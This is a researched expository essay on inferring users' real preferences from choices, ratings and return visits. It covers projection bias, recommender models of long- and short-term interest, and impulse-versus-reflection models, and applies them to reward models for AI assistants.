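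Both gaps have two possible explanations. The employees may have answered as a responsible person would, to impress the surveyor or protect their self-image. Or they may have meant it and then procrastinated, in which case the survey answer was a better guide to their interests than the payroll records. Under active decisions, many employees joined as soon as they had to choose, which supports the second explanation for them. The smokers' failed attempts also took effort, which is evidence that they meant it when they said they wanted to quit.

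Beshears and colleagues argue that economists should give stated preferences some weight because people signal with their actions as well as with their words. Researchers can also ask about preferences when there is no choice to observe. For example, a diner can say four hours before dinner how many courses they intend to eat, while the restaurant sees only what they order. People can also say how confident they are in a choice, and investors who choose cheap index funds are more confident than those who choose expensive ones. An assistant could ask the student in the afternoon how the evening session should go, and how sure they are.

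The timing matters because people forecast their own tastes poorly. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, describe a tendency to exaggerate how closely future tastes will resemble present ones. As Bushong (2024) explains in *Choice over Time*, people with *projection bias* know which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. In the simplest version of the model, a person's prediction is a weighted average of two values:

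predicted value tomorrow = (1 − α) × true value tomorrow + α × value in today's state

An α of zero means perfect foresight. Suppose a worked explanation is worth 2 to the exhausted student now and will be worth 10 after a night's sleep, while a bare answer is worth 5 on both days. With α = 0.7, the student predicts that tomorrow's explanation will be worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, which is less than 5, and so types "from now on, only give me answers". The student means this as a lasting preference, but it comes from one night's tiredness. An assistant that saves explicit instructions to memory would store it along with the student's real goals.

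Laboratory evidence supports this pattern for hunger and for work. de-Magistris and Gracia (2016), in *Assessing Projection Bias in Consumers' Food Preferences*, ran auctions in which people bid real money for cheese. Hungry participants offered a higher premium than full ones, even for a future time when they would be full. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2024), in *Failures in Forecasting*, found that workers mispredicted both their own future willingness to work and other people's. Errors about other people matter for reward models because a well-rested paid rater may have to judge what a tired user needed.

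A deeper objection is that people may have no settled preference until somebody asks. In *Diversification Bias*, Read and Loewenstein (1995) found that people choose more variety when they decide all at once what they will consume later than when they choose each item just before consuming it. Neither procedure is obviously neutral, and Read et al. end their film study by asking which comes closer to what people "really" want. The contribution rates at the employer that changed its default also suggest that many employees had no particular percentage in mind. If preferences are partly constructed when people are asked about them, a sign-up questionnaire with ten questions about reply style may produce a varied profile that the user would never have asked for turn by turn.

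### Steering a recommender in words

One recent system puts stated and revealed preferences into a single score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let people steer a film recommender by typing requests such as "movies with inclement weather". A conventional recommender predicts how likely a user is to click on, like or otherwise engage with each item, and ranks items by a weighted sum of those predictions. CTRL-Rec adds a term for the request:

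score = engagement score + w × v(user, item, request)

Here *v* estimates how satisfied the user would be with the item, given what they asked for, and *w* sets how much this estimate counts. To train *v*, the researchers created 220,000 examples by having one language model invent requests for users of MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings, and another judge how well randomly chosen films matched them. They then trained smaller models to imitate these judgements, so that handling a new request takes one quick computation instead of a separate judgement of every film. The stated preference therefore enters the score as a language model's interpretation of the user's words.

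Carroll and colleagues tested the system with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each participant looked for films for eight minutes with only genre and decade filters, and for eight minutes with the filters and typed requests, in varying order. On seven-point scales, they rated the version with requests higher for ease of expressing their preferences (6.2 against 3.2), control (5.4 against 4.4) and satisfaction with its recommendations (5.7 against 4.9). It also showed them fewer films they had already seen (5% against 15%). They marked 16% of its recommendations as interesting, compared with 14% without requests, not a significant difference.

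The results are good evidence that people like being able to say what they want, but weaker evidence that engagement doesn't suffer, because eight-minute trials with nineteen people could easily miss a moderate loss. The study also didn't track which films participants went on to watch. This matters because Milkman and colleagues' customers asked for worthy films too, and then put off watching them. A request in CTRL-Rec can be a standing rule such as "never recommend me war movies" or a wish for one evening, and the scoring formula treats both alike unless the wording makes the difference clear.

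A developer could add the same kind of term to a reward model. In the earlier example, where a student picked the bare answer on seven nights out of ten, the best-fitting reward model scored it about 0.85 points above the explanation. Suppose a language model rates the explanation one point higher for serving the student's stated exam goal. The explanation then scores higher overall whenever *w* is above 0.85. The developer can't work out from the students' picks what *w* should be. Recommender platforms usually set such weights by testing different values on different users, and if they judge the results by engagement, they will favour whatever weight gets the most clicks. Carroll and colleagues suggest that users might set the weight themselves, but a student who chose a high value in the afternoon could lower it at midnight.

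## Separate models of long-term and short-term interest in recommender systems

A CTRL-Rec user can say that a wish applies only to tonight, but most recommender systems have to infer whether an interest is temporary from a record of clicks, views and purchases. Many therefore keep two summaries of each user. A slow summary covers the whole history and changes little with each new click, while a fast one follows the latest actions. The system then calculates how much weight to give each summary for each item it might show.

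Older recommenders mostly modelled only long-term or only short-term interests, as Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2022) recount in *Disentangling Long and Short-Term Interests for Recommendation*. Collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar records liked, captures lasting tastes but ignores the order of a user's actions. Recurrent neural networks, which read a history one action at a time, use the order but tend to favour the most recent actions. GRU4Rec introduced these networks to session-based recommendation in 2015. Later systems combined the two approaches. SLi-Rec (2019), for example, uses collaborative filtering for long-term interests and a recurrent network for short-term ones. *Lifelong Sequential Modeling with Personalized Memorization for User Response Prediction* (2019) models more than two timescales, using a stack of memories in which the lower layers update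 more often.

### One evening of baby clothes

Suppose a regular buyer of electronics has 40 recorded clicks. The first 30, spread over a week, are on electronics, and the last ten, all from this evening, are on baby clothes. The recommender describes every item with two numbers, one for electronics and one for baby clothes. (Real systems learn dozens of numbers per item, without such neat meanings.) The average of all 40 clicks is (0.75, 0.25), and the average of the last three is (0, 1). If these serve as the long-term and short-term interests, the recommender blends them with a *fusion weight*, α:

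blended interest = α × long-term interest + (1 − α) × short-term interest

| α | Electronics | Baby clothes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.925 |
| 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.775 |
| 0.7 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.325 |

Electronics lead only when α is above two thirds. But α can differ between items, even for the same user at the same moment. If the model uses 0.3 for a sleepsuit and 0.6 for a pair of headphones, the sleepsuit scores 0.775 and the headphones score 0.45, twice what they would score at 0.3. Baby clothes then fill the top of the page, but headphones still rank above items the shopper has never looked at.

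The evening has also changed the long-term interest, a quarter of which is now baby clothes. Averaging over clicks gives an evening with ten clicks ten times the weight of an evening with one. Averaging over conversation turns similarly overstates the user's mood during one long conversation. Whether the change is a mistake depends on why the shopper was looking at baby clothes, which the recommender doesn't know. It is a mistake if the shopper is buying a present for a colleague, but if the shopper is expecting a child, the long-term interest should change, probably by more than it has.

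### Two encoders and what keeps them apart

Zheng and colleagues learn the two summaries instead of using plain averages. Their method works as follows:

1. A long-term encoder takes a weighted average of every item in the history. It sets the weights by comparing each item with a fixed vector that the model has learned for that user.
2. A short-term encoder passes the history through a recurrent network, whose state changes with every action, and takes a weighted average of the network's outputs. Here the weights depend on the sequence of actions, so they shift as the user goes on clicking.
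3. The method computes two *proxies*, which stand in for the labels that nobody has. The long-term proxy is the plain average of the whole history. The short-term proxy is the plain average of the last three or five items, depending on the dataset.
4. A *contrastive loss* penalises the encoders unless each summary is closer to its own proxy than to the other one, and each proxy is closer to its own summary than to the other one.
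5. A small network computes α from the history, the candidate item and both summaries. Another network turns the blended interest into a predicted chance of a click.

One version of the contrastive loss is max(0, d(own) − d(other) + m), where *d* is the distance from a summary to a proxy and *m* is a margin. If the long-term summary is 0.4 from its own proxy and 0.6 from the other, a margin of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.3. The loss reaches zero once the other proxy is at least 0.5 further away than its own. Training minimises the error in predicting clicks plus 0.1 times the contrastive loss.

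Without step 4, both encoders would read the same history and learn only from whether the final prediction was right, so nothing would make the first capture long-term interests and the second short-term ones. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pair of encoders in which each summary is 60% what it should be and 40% the other. In the baby-clothes example, the "long-term" summary becomes (0.45, 0.55) and the "short-term" one (0.30, 0.70), so baby clothes lead at every value of α. If a developer set α to 0.9 to favour the shopper's lasting tastes, electronics would score 0.435, compared with 0.675 if the summaries were properly separated.

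*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) shows how general this problem is. It proves that when data arise from several independent hidden factors, there are always infinitely many other sets of factors, each a thorough mixture of the originals, that would produce exactly the same data. For instance, if *x* and *y* are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero, then (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 are also independent and follow that curve, and no amount of data can show which pair is the real one. Only assumptions built into the model, or some form of supervision, can identify the original factors. When Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on image data, the random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

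The theorem concerns models of how data arise, so it applies to click predictors only by analogy. Building SLi-Rec's two halves differently is also a kind of assumption, and could be enough to separate the interests in some cases. But the proxies make the assumption explicit by defining a short-term interest as whatever the last few items have in common, a definition that the designers chose and the data can't confirm.

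Zheng and colleagues don't force the summaries of a user's long-term and short-term interests to differ, because the two interests are the same for someone who only buys clothes. When they added a penalty for similarity, predictions got worse.

### How much the separation helps

The tests used nine days of clicks from 36,915 users of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and seven days of clicks from 60,813 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. "Long-term" therefore means about a week, and most goals a person would bring to an assistant last longer than that.

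In the table, AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one, so random guessing would score 0.5. NDCG@2 is higher when the clicked item comes first or second in the ranking.

| Model | Interests modelled | Taobao AUC | Taobao NDCG@2 | Kuaishou AUC | Kuaishou NDCG@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIN | Long-term | 0.764 | 0.235 | 0.616 | 0.916 |
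| SASRec | Short-term | 0.860 | 0.334 | 0.820 | 0.938 |
| SURGE | Short-term | 0.891 | 0.363 | 0.853 | 0.950 |
| SLi-Rec | Both, no proxies | 0.866 | 0.297 | 0.798 | 0.932 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Both, with proxies | 0.895 | 0.379 | 0.856 | 0.954 |

The new method beat SLi-Rec comfortably and SURGE narrowly. Its NDCG@2 was 4.5% higher than SURGE's on Taobao and 0.5% higher on Kuaishou. The paper's introduction mentions a gain of over 10.7%, which the results don't support. SLi-Rec did worse than SURGE, which doesn't model long-term interests separately, so having two summaries isn't an advantage in itself.

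Removing the contrastive loss on Kuaishou lowered AUC averaged over users by about 0.01, which is roughly the method's whole lead over SURGE on that measure. Every fixed value of α did worse than the learned one. Some less prominent choices had even larger effects on Kuaishou, where switching to another version of the contrastive loss lowered AUC from 0.856 to 0.810 and using a standard recurrent network lowered it to 0.826. Because these choices matter so much, the narrow lead over SURGE is weak evidence that separating long-term and short-term interest is what helped.

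In a second test, Zheng and colleagues checked whether the summaries hold what their names suggest. They assumed that purchases and likes reflect long-term interests more than clicks do, because they take more money or time. A model trained on clicks should then give the long-term summary more weight when predicting purchases or likes. The average α did rise, from 0.344 for clicks to 0.357 for purchases on Taobao, and from 0.253 for clicks to 0.276 for likes on Kuaishou, while SLi-Rec's average fell on Taobao. The increases are small, and the assumption is doubtful, since a shopper may buy one expensive pram and never want another. Shuffling each user's history gave clearer results. On Taobao, it made clicks harder to predict (AUC fell from 0.889 to 0.841) and purchases slightly easier (0.862 to 0.879), so purchases seem to depend less than clicks on what people looked at last.

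Zheng and colleagues' method did less well when other researchers ran it. *SLSREC* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared it with SASRec, a 2018 model that reads the history as one sequence, and SASRec had the higher NDCG@2 on two of three shopping datasets. The system proposed in *SLSREC* starts a new session when the gap between two actions exceeds a threshold, set between 30 minutes and a day depending on the dataset. It takes the short-term interest from the latest session and the long-term interest from all earlier ones, so an evening of looking at baby clothes can't affect the long-term interest until the next session starts. This system did better than Zheng and colleagues' method on all three datasets, but SASRec had the best NDCG@2 on one of them.

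Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of their system one at a time. Removing the contrastive loss lowered NDCG@2 by 0.2% to 5%, removing the long-term encoder lowered it by 5% to 10%, and removing the short-term encoder lowered it by more than 70%. They conclude that short-term interests matter most, which is probably true for predicting the next click. But without its short-term encoder, the system did worse on every dataset than NCF, a model that ignores the order of actions. A long-term summary should be able to match NCF, so the system without the short-term encoder may have been badly trained.

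### Recommenders in 2025 and 2026

Recent production systems still separate long-term from short-term history, but many of them don't use a single weight to combine the two. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes Kuaishou's recommender, which uses a user's last 20 interactions, 256 interactions that showed strong engagement, and a compressed record of up to 100,000 videos. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, takes all of these as one input and learns which parts to attend to. Pinterest's *TransAct V2* (2025) also combines recent actions with a lifelong history.

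The fashion retailer Zalando has a simpler design, described in *Long-Term Embeddings for Balanced Personalization* (Dzhoha and Malykh, 2026). It averages the items a customer interacted with over the past year, excluding the most recent 60 days, and places the result in front of the customer's recent actions as if it were one more item. Including the last 60 days lowered ranking quality by 0.5%, because during training the average revealed some of the items the model was supposed to predict. Blending in the average after the transformer had processed the recent actions was worse than not using it at all.

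In a live test, the year-long average raised engagement by 1.16% among customers who were browsing. Among customers who typed a search, engagement rose by 0.15%, which was not significant. Dzhoha and Malykh suggest that a profile adds less when someone has just stated a need.

How often a user's profile is refreshed may matter as much as how much history it covers. *KuaFu* (2026) reports a live test in which sales rose by 1.37% after a profile covering two years and refreshed weekly replaced one covering one year and refreshed monthly. The test changed both features at once, so it can't show which one helped.

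Research systems now track interests at more than two speeds. In *MARS*, Yin, Dong and colleagues (2026) first examined a recommender that compresses each user's history into a single memory. From that memory they could recover 31% of the variation in what users had watched at least 200 steps earlier, but only 4% for their last 30 videos. They replaced the single memory with four, whose contents lose half their weight after 5, 25, 125 and 625 interactions respectively. After ten clicks on baby clothes, the fastest memory retains 25% of its earlier electronics content and the slowest retains 99%. The recoverable share became 14% for recent videos and 19% for old ones, so the new design mostly exchanged old information for recent. Predictions still improved, with AUC rising from 0.793 to 0.804, and the advantage nearly tripled just after a user's behaviour changed.

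Designers also have to choose whether to define "recent" by count or by time. With a count, if the baby-clothes shopper comes back a month later, their last three clicks still count as recent. *IntentRec* (Oh, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a Netflix system, uses a time window such as an hour, a day or a week, because people watch at very different rates. The paper's example of a short-term interest is someone who watches horror films with friends but not alone, though neither a count nor a time window would directly detect that friends are present.

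### From clicks to conversation

All these methods separate interests by how quickly they change, not by whether people endorse or regret them. The man who has read the news in bed for years would have a long-term summary full of news, and a higher α would bring him more of it. Training also fits α only to predict the next click, and engagement is a poor measure of benefit, as the next section explains. α therefore predicts which interest will drive the next click, so an assistant can't use it to decide which one to serve. For the student from the first section, a well-trained α would be close to zero at turn nine, and the system would correctly predict a preference for the bare answer.

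Conversations also provide far fewer observations. For users with fewer than 500 recorded interactions, the four memories of Yin and colleagues improved AUC by only 0.0005, and few people have had 500 sessions with an assistant. An average of the last three turns would often cover a single topic.

However, a conversational turn contains much more information than a click. Sabouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of LLMs in Temporal User Profiling for Recommendation*, had a language model write one description of each user's lasting tastes and another of their recent ones, then combined the two using a learned weight. On Amazon film data, with about 12 interactions per user, the top 20 recommendations based on both descriptions included 25% more of the items users went on to choose than those based on a single general description. On video games, with fewer than five interactions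 per user, a simpler method did better on three of four measures. It also combined separate recent and older interests using a learned weight, but represented them with numerical averages of the items instead of written descriptions. Sabouri and colleagues suspect that written descriptions add less for less active users because their tastes are steadier, but four or five interactions may also be too few to reveal a change.

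A user in conversation can also explain an interest directly. An assistant learns more about how long the interest will last from "It's for my sister's baby shower" than from ten clicks. Some platforms already accept this kind of statement. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes a tool that lets people post a request to see more or less of a topic, which adjusts their feed for three days. Because the term is fixed, the system doesn't have to guess whether the request is lasting. Three days may suit a basketball game, but it is too long for a student who wants quick answers until bedtime and too short for one preparing for an exam next month.

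## Inferring endorsed goals when behaviour includes impulse

To help the man with the news habit, a recommender would have to infer that some of what he does is impulse. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the problem to hosting a party. The host can't tell from an empty bowl of crisps whether the guest who emptied it wants more or hopes the host will move the bowl.

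### Two selves in one session

Their model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, which they call system 1 and system 2. The user works through a stream of items, such as videos or posts. In a conversation with an assistant, each turn would be an item. Four quantities describe the session:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is interested.
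- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item triggers the impulsive self, so that the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self gets value from every item. Interest ends with probability 1 − q after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each item adds v and takes away W, for an average total of (v − W)/(1 − q).

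The second phase starts when the reflective self has had enough. The user can leave only when an item fails to trigger the impulsive self. That may happen at once, and on average it takes another p/(1 − p) items. These are worth nothing to the reflective self and still cost W each, so the user loses pW/(1 − p). Adding the two phases gives:

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

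The reflective self foresees all this and doesn't open the app if the utility would be negative. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the formulas give:

| p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

If a platform made its content steadily more moreish, sessions would lengthen until the user abruptly quit. When only moreishness (p) changes, as here, sessions are longest exactly where the user's utility reaches zero.

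Better content also lengthens sessions. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the length doubles from 5 to 10, and so does the utility. A ten-item session can therefore be worth 10 to the user or nothing. The length formula doesn't include v, the value of each item, so v can change without affecting session length, provided the user still visits.

Even the full distribution of session lengths isn't enough to infer a user's utility. Session length depends on two random waits, one for the reflective self to lose interest and one for the impulsive self to let go. Their order doesn't affect the total, so swapping p and q leaves the distribution unchanged, but it can change the utility. With v = 4 and W = 1, a user with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 gets a utility of 14, while one with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 gets 2.

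Impulse isn't always harmful, because gripping content can also be better. Suppose v = 2 + p, with W and q as in the table. Utility then rises with p at first, peaking at about 6.5 when p is 0.55 and sessions last about six items. A platform that maximised session length would raise p to 0.90, where sessions last more than 14 items and are worth nothing. Engagement can also mislead when there is no impulse, if content takes longer to deliver less. With p = 0, lowering v from 2 to 1.2 and raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the session length and cuts utility from 5 to 2. An assistant could have this effect by giving a recipe one step per turn.

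The student who types "just give me the answer" fits this model badly, because in the model impulse keeps people in a session, and this student wants to end one. So a developer can't solve the problem by rewarding short sessions instead of long ones. The model better describes someone who keeps chatting with an AI companion long after they meant to go to bed.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest three kinds of extra data that a platform could collect. It could ask users how much they had wanted to consume. If a user wanted five items and consumed nine, the four extra items imply that p, the chance that impulse carries the user on to another item, is 0.8. The platform could also insert a break, when users continuing on impulse should tend to leave and interested users should tend to stay. Finally, it could track the number of active users alongside session length, since content that is harder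 to stop consuming drives some people away but keeps the rest for longer. The paper is theoretical, and they did not test any of these methods on real users.

### Many explanations for the same behaviour

These proposals work because the model specifies in advance how the two selves behave and treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn from a person's behaviour alone, without such assumptions. They describe the person by a *reward function*, which scores how much the person wants each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour with whatever biases the person has.

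Suppose the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function at all is still compatible with that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour regardless. Take a student who asks for explanations in the afternoon and answers at midnight:

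| What the student wants | How the student chooses |
|---|---|
| To understand statistics | Sensibly by day, on impulse at night |
| Explanations in the afternoon, answers at midnight | Perfectly |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed routine |
| Answers in the afternoon, explanations at midnight | By always picking the worse option |

All four accounts predict the same requests, so no further requests could rule any of them out.

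Scientists often break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. The last three accounts are about as short as possible because they contain little more than the behaviour itself and a short instruction. The first also has to specify how strong the impulse is and when it occurs, which probably makes it longer. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the last three are this short in any reasonable programming language, but they can argue only informally that the sensible first account is longer. They also prove that reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

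Nobody would believe the last account, and people often agree about when a friend is acting against their own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this agreement must rest on shared *normative assumptions* about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, because observation alone can't produce it. The theorem matters in practice because the second account is plausible, and standard RLHF comes close to adopting it. The Bradley-Terry formula treats every choice as an accurate report of what the rater values, apart from random error.

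Asking people directly doesn't avoid the problem, because answering is also behaviour, and a developer has to assume that people mean what they say.

### Modelling the bias

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, state their assumptions explicitly and then infer as much as they can. They use a form of *inverse planning*, which works backwards from actions to the wants and beliefs that best explain them, and apply it to simulated people walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Some of these simulated people have present bias, modelled by dividing the value of anything *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where a larger *k* means more impatience. "Naive" people don't foresee that their preferences will change on the way, while "sophisticated" people do.

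Alice, who is naive, sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to another branch closer to where she started. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Her detour is informative because she accepts the extra distance to keep away from something she would otherwise choose.

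The program models many possible people, who differ in how much they like each restaurant, what they believe about opening hours, how impatient they are, whether they foresee their own impatience and how randomly they act. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each person is given that route. Evans and colleagues gave it three trips by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by Beth's detour. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A version without present bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and could account for the café trip only as a random slip.

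Fifty human judges saw the same three trips, and 54% said the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with their program, but in a group of fifty it is hardly different from an even split. A second experiment gives better evidence that people reason this way. Its 120 participants, who had already seen two trips suggesting a taste for the café, rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of what happened next. In another experiment, participants without that background rated explanations based on false beliefs or plain preferences above temptation. Human observers, too, seem to need some history before they see a choice as a lapse.

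None of these experiments compared the inferences with what real people turned out to want, because the diners were simulated. The following example, with made-up probabilities, shows how much the result depends on which explanations of behaviour the developer includes. Suppose a student asks for an explanation one afternoon and for just the answers on two nights.

| Account of the student | Explanation in the afternoon | Answer on a given night | All three requests |
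|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers answers | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.128 |
| Wants explanations but gives in at night | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.441 |
| Has different, equally genuine wants at night | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.441 |

If the developer considers only the first two accounts and treats them as equally likely at first, the second ends up with a probability of 78%. Adding the third gives the second and third 44% each, and they stay equal however many sessions follow. The lunch program avoids this tie because it gives each restaurant a fixed value and treats changes of mind along the way as bias. It also assumes a particular discounting formula and a limited range of randomness. When Evans and colleagues assigned a lower prior probability to very random behaviour, the probability that the person preferred the café rose above 59%.

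A reward model could use the same approach if the developer had choices made both in advance and at the time. If the student picks the bare answer on seven nights out of ten, the model scores it 0.85 points above the explanation. When choosing in the afternoon for the same night, the student might instead pick the explanation seven times out of ten, which would put it 0.85 points ahead. A developer who assumed that impulse doesn't affect the afternoon choices would attribute the 1.7-point difference between the two results to temptation and train the assistant on the afternoon scores.

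### Choosing on impulse and rating on reflection

Most platforms don't have choices made in advance, but many have ratings. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, assume that people think harder when they rate something than when they choose it. They give each option two hidden values. *Enrichment* is what the user really wants to get from it, and *temptation* is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

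choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

The user's rating depends on a score of the same form, but with a larger weight, *f*, on enrichment. The table uses *c* = 0.4, *f* = 0.8 and invented values for a student late at night.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 2 | 9 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Hint | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Worked explanation | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
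| Video app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Going to bed | 9 | 3 | 5.4 | 7.8 |

The student picks the bare answer but would give the explanation a higher rating. A developer who knew both scores and both weights could recover each option's enrichment and temptation by solving two equations. But the weights are hidden, and the result depends on which is larger. If c were 0.8 and f were 0.4, the same scores would give the bare answer an enrichment of 7.6 and the explanation 4. It seems fair to assume that a film reviewer writing the next day has reflected, but a thumbs-up clicked seconds after a reply may be as impulsive as the request.

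Anwar and colleagues also argue that a recommender should maximise how much people are actually enriched, which can differ from how enriching its recommendations are. One of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from a DVD rental service, returned it unwatched four months later, and eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there were fewer other things to do.

The best response also depends on what the student would otherwise do. Suppose the assistant has decided not to give the bare answer, and the student's alternative is a video app. If the assistant offers the explanation, the student opens the app, which is slightly more tempting (5.2 against 5.0), and gets an enrichment of 1. A hint would keep the student working, for an enrichment of 6. But if the alternative is going to bed, the hint keeps the student up for something worth 6 when sleep is worth 9.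 The explanation is then better because it is less tempting and the student goes to bed.

An assistant will rarely know which situation it is in. Anwar and colleagues prove that a recommender should maximise expected enrichment one round at a time, but they assume the recommender knows everything except which alternative the user has at that moment. They report that their method beat recommenders based on choices alone or on enrichment alone, in simulations and on the MovieLens film data.

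### What it costs users to steer an algorithm

Users can also try to correct a system by refusing what tempts them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyses when this is worth the effort. In the model, a user's reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self determines for how long. The algorithm maximises time spent and can offer either a tempting item or one that is better for the user but less gripping. It offers the tempting one by default because enough other users genuinely want it.

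A user who always accepts the tempting item gets r(a) at every step. One who refuses it gets nothing now, but the refusal reveals what they want, and they get r(b) from the next step onwards. If the user multiplies the value of each further step by γ, refusing pays when γ × r(b) is greater than r(a). Shirali expresses this as a minimum planning horizon, where the horizon is 1/(1 − γ):

minimum horizon = r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

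If the two items are worth 10 and 5, the user has to look about two steps ahead. At 10 and 8, the minimum is five steps, and at 10 and 9 it is ten. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the tempting item every time, and the algorithm can't distinguish them from someone who really wants it.

A button for showing disinterest lowers the minimum horizon, even if clicking it is a small nuisance. If the items are worth 10 and 8, the tempting one holds the user's attention for twice as long, and clicking subtracts 1 from the user's payoff, the minimum falls from 5 steps to 3.5. It falls because the user can reveal their preference without giving up the tempting item every time it appears. The least patient users still don't click, so a developer who treats the absence of complaints as approval will misread the people who most need help.

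Shirali also applies the model to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that repeatedly affirms its clients may keep them talking longer while delaying their progress. The model assumes that people know how much each kind of reply is worth to them, but someone in therapy may not, so the actual burden could be heavier than the formula predicts.

### Return visits as evidence

Return visits need no extra effort from users. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, start from the idea that a worthwhile session goes on bringing people back for some time, while the pull of a merely gripping one soon fades. They model visits as a *Hawkes process*, a description of events at random times in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. The rate at which a user visits is:

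rate = μ + the sum, over past sessions, of a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s)

Here *μ* is a base rate and *s* is the time since a given session. *a₁* is the number of further visits that session is expected to trigger directly through impulse, and *a₂* is the number it is expected to trigger directly through usefulness. The decay rates *β₁* and *β₂* set how quickly each effect fades, and the model requires impulse to fade faster.

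Agarwal and colleagues use decay rates of 4 and 1 in most of their simulations. If time is in days, a purely gripping session with a₁ = 0.4 and a purely useful one with a₂ = 0.4 add the following to the visit rate:

| Time since the session | Gripping session | Useful session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 12 hours | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 1 day | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.001 | 0.05 |

Each session triggers 0.4 further visits in total, so a developer would need to look at when visits happen, because counting them would show no difference. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could maximise daily active users with gripping content.

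In the full model, a₁ and a₂ depend on how well a session's content matches two hidden profiles of the user, one of impulses and one of what the user finds useful. The method selects the profiles and decay rates that make the recorded visit times most probable. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, it finds the true ones. They assume that the two decay rates differ, that the platform already knows the features of its items, and that a session's content doesn't depend on when the user visited before. Most real recommenders violate the last assumption, as does an assistant that remembers earlier conversations.

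The amount of data the method needs is also a problem. One of the experiments used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, though a platform could pool data from people who behave alike. When the two decay rates were equal, the estimated profiles were badly wrong even with that much data. When the rates differed, ranking items by the "useful" profile achieved the highest possible utility, while ranking them by a mixture of both profiles lost nearly half of that utility when the profiles conflicted mildly. But the simulated users followed the model the method assumes, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the method on real users.

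A fall in return visits is also hard to interpret. In the model in *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), good recommendations raise the rate at which a user comes back, but heavy use depletes their interest, so a user may stay away for a while even when the recommendations were good. Users may also leave an assistant because it helped them, as when a student passes a statistics exam and no longer needs help with the subject.

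The most serious difficulty is dependence. Agarwal and colleagues' method labels whichever effect fades more slowly as usefulness. If a habit outlasts the benefit of the sessions that created it, the method will mislabel the habit as usefulness and recommend more of whatever feeds it. The researchers say that they don't model long-term addiction, but they cite evidence that usefulness and retention tend to go together, and they expect their method to point in the right direction on average. That seems plausible for people choosing films.

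Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past use changes the value of both using something and going without it. Their formula can show how addiction affects return visits. With v = 2, q = 0.8 and p = 0.85, an average session contains five items worth 2 each and then about 5.7 worth nothing, or 0.94 per item. A user whose alternative is worth 1 stays away. If addiction reduces that value to 0.8, the same user starts coming back, although the sessions are no better and the user is worse off than before.

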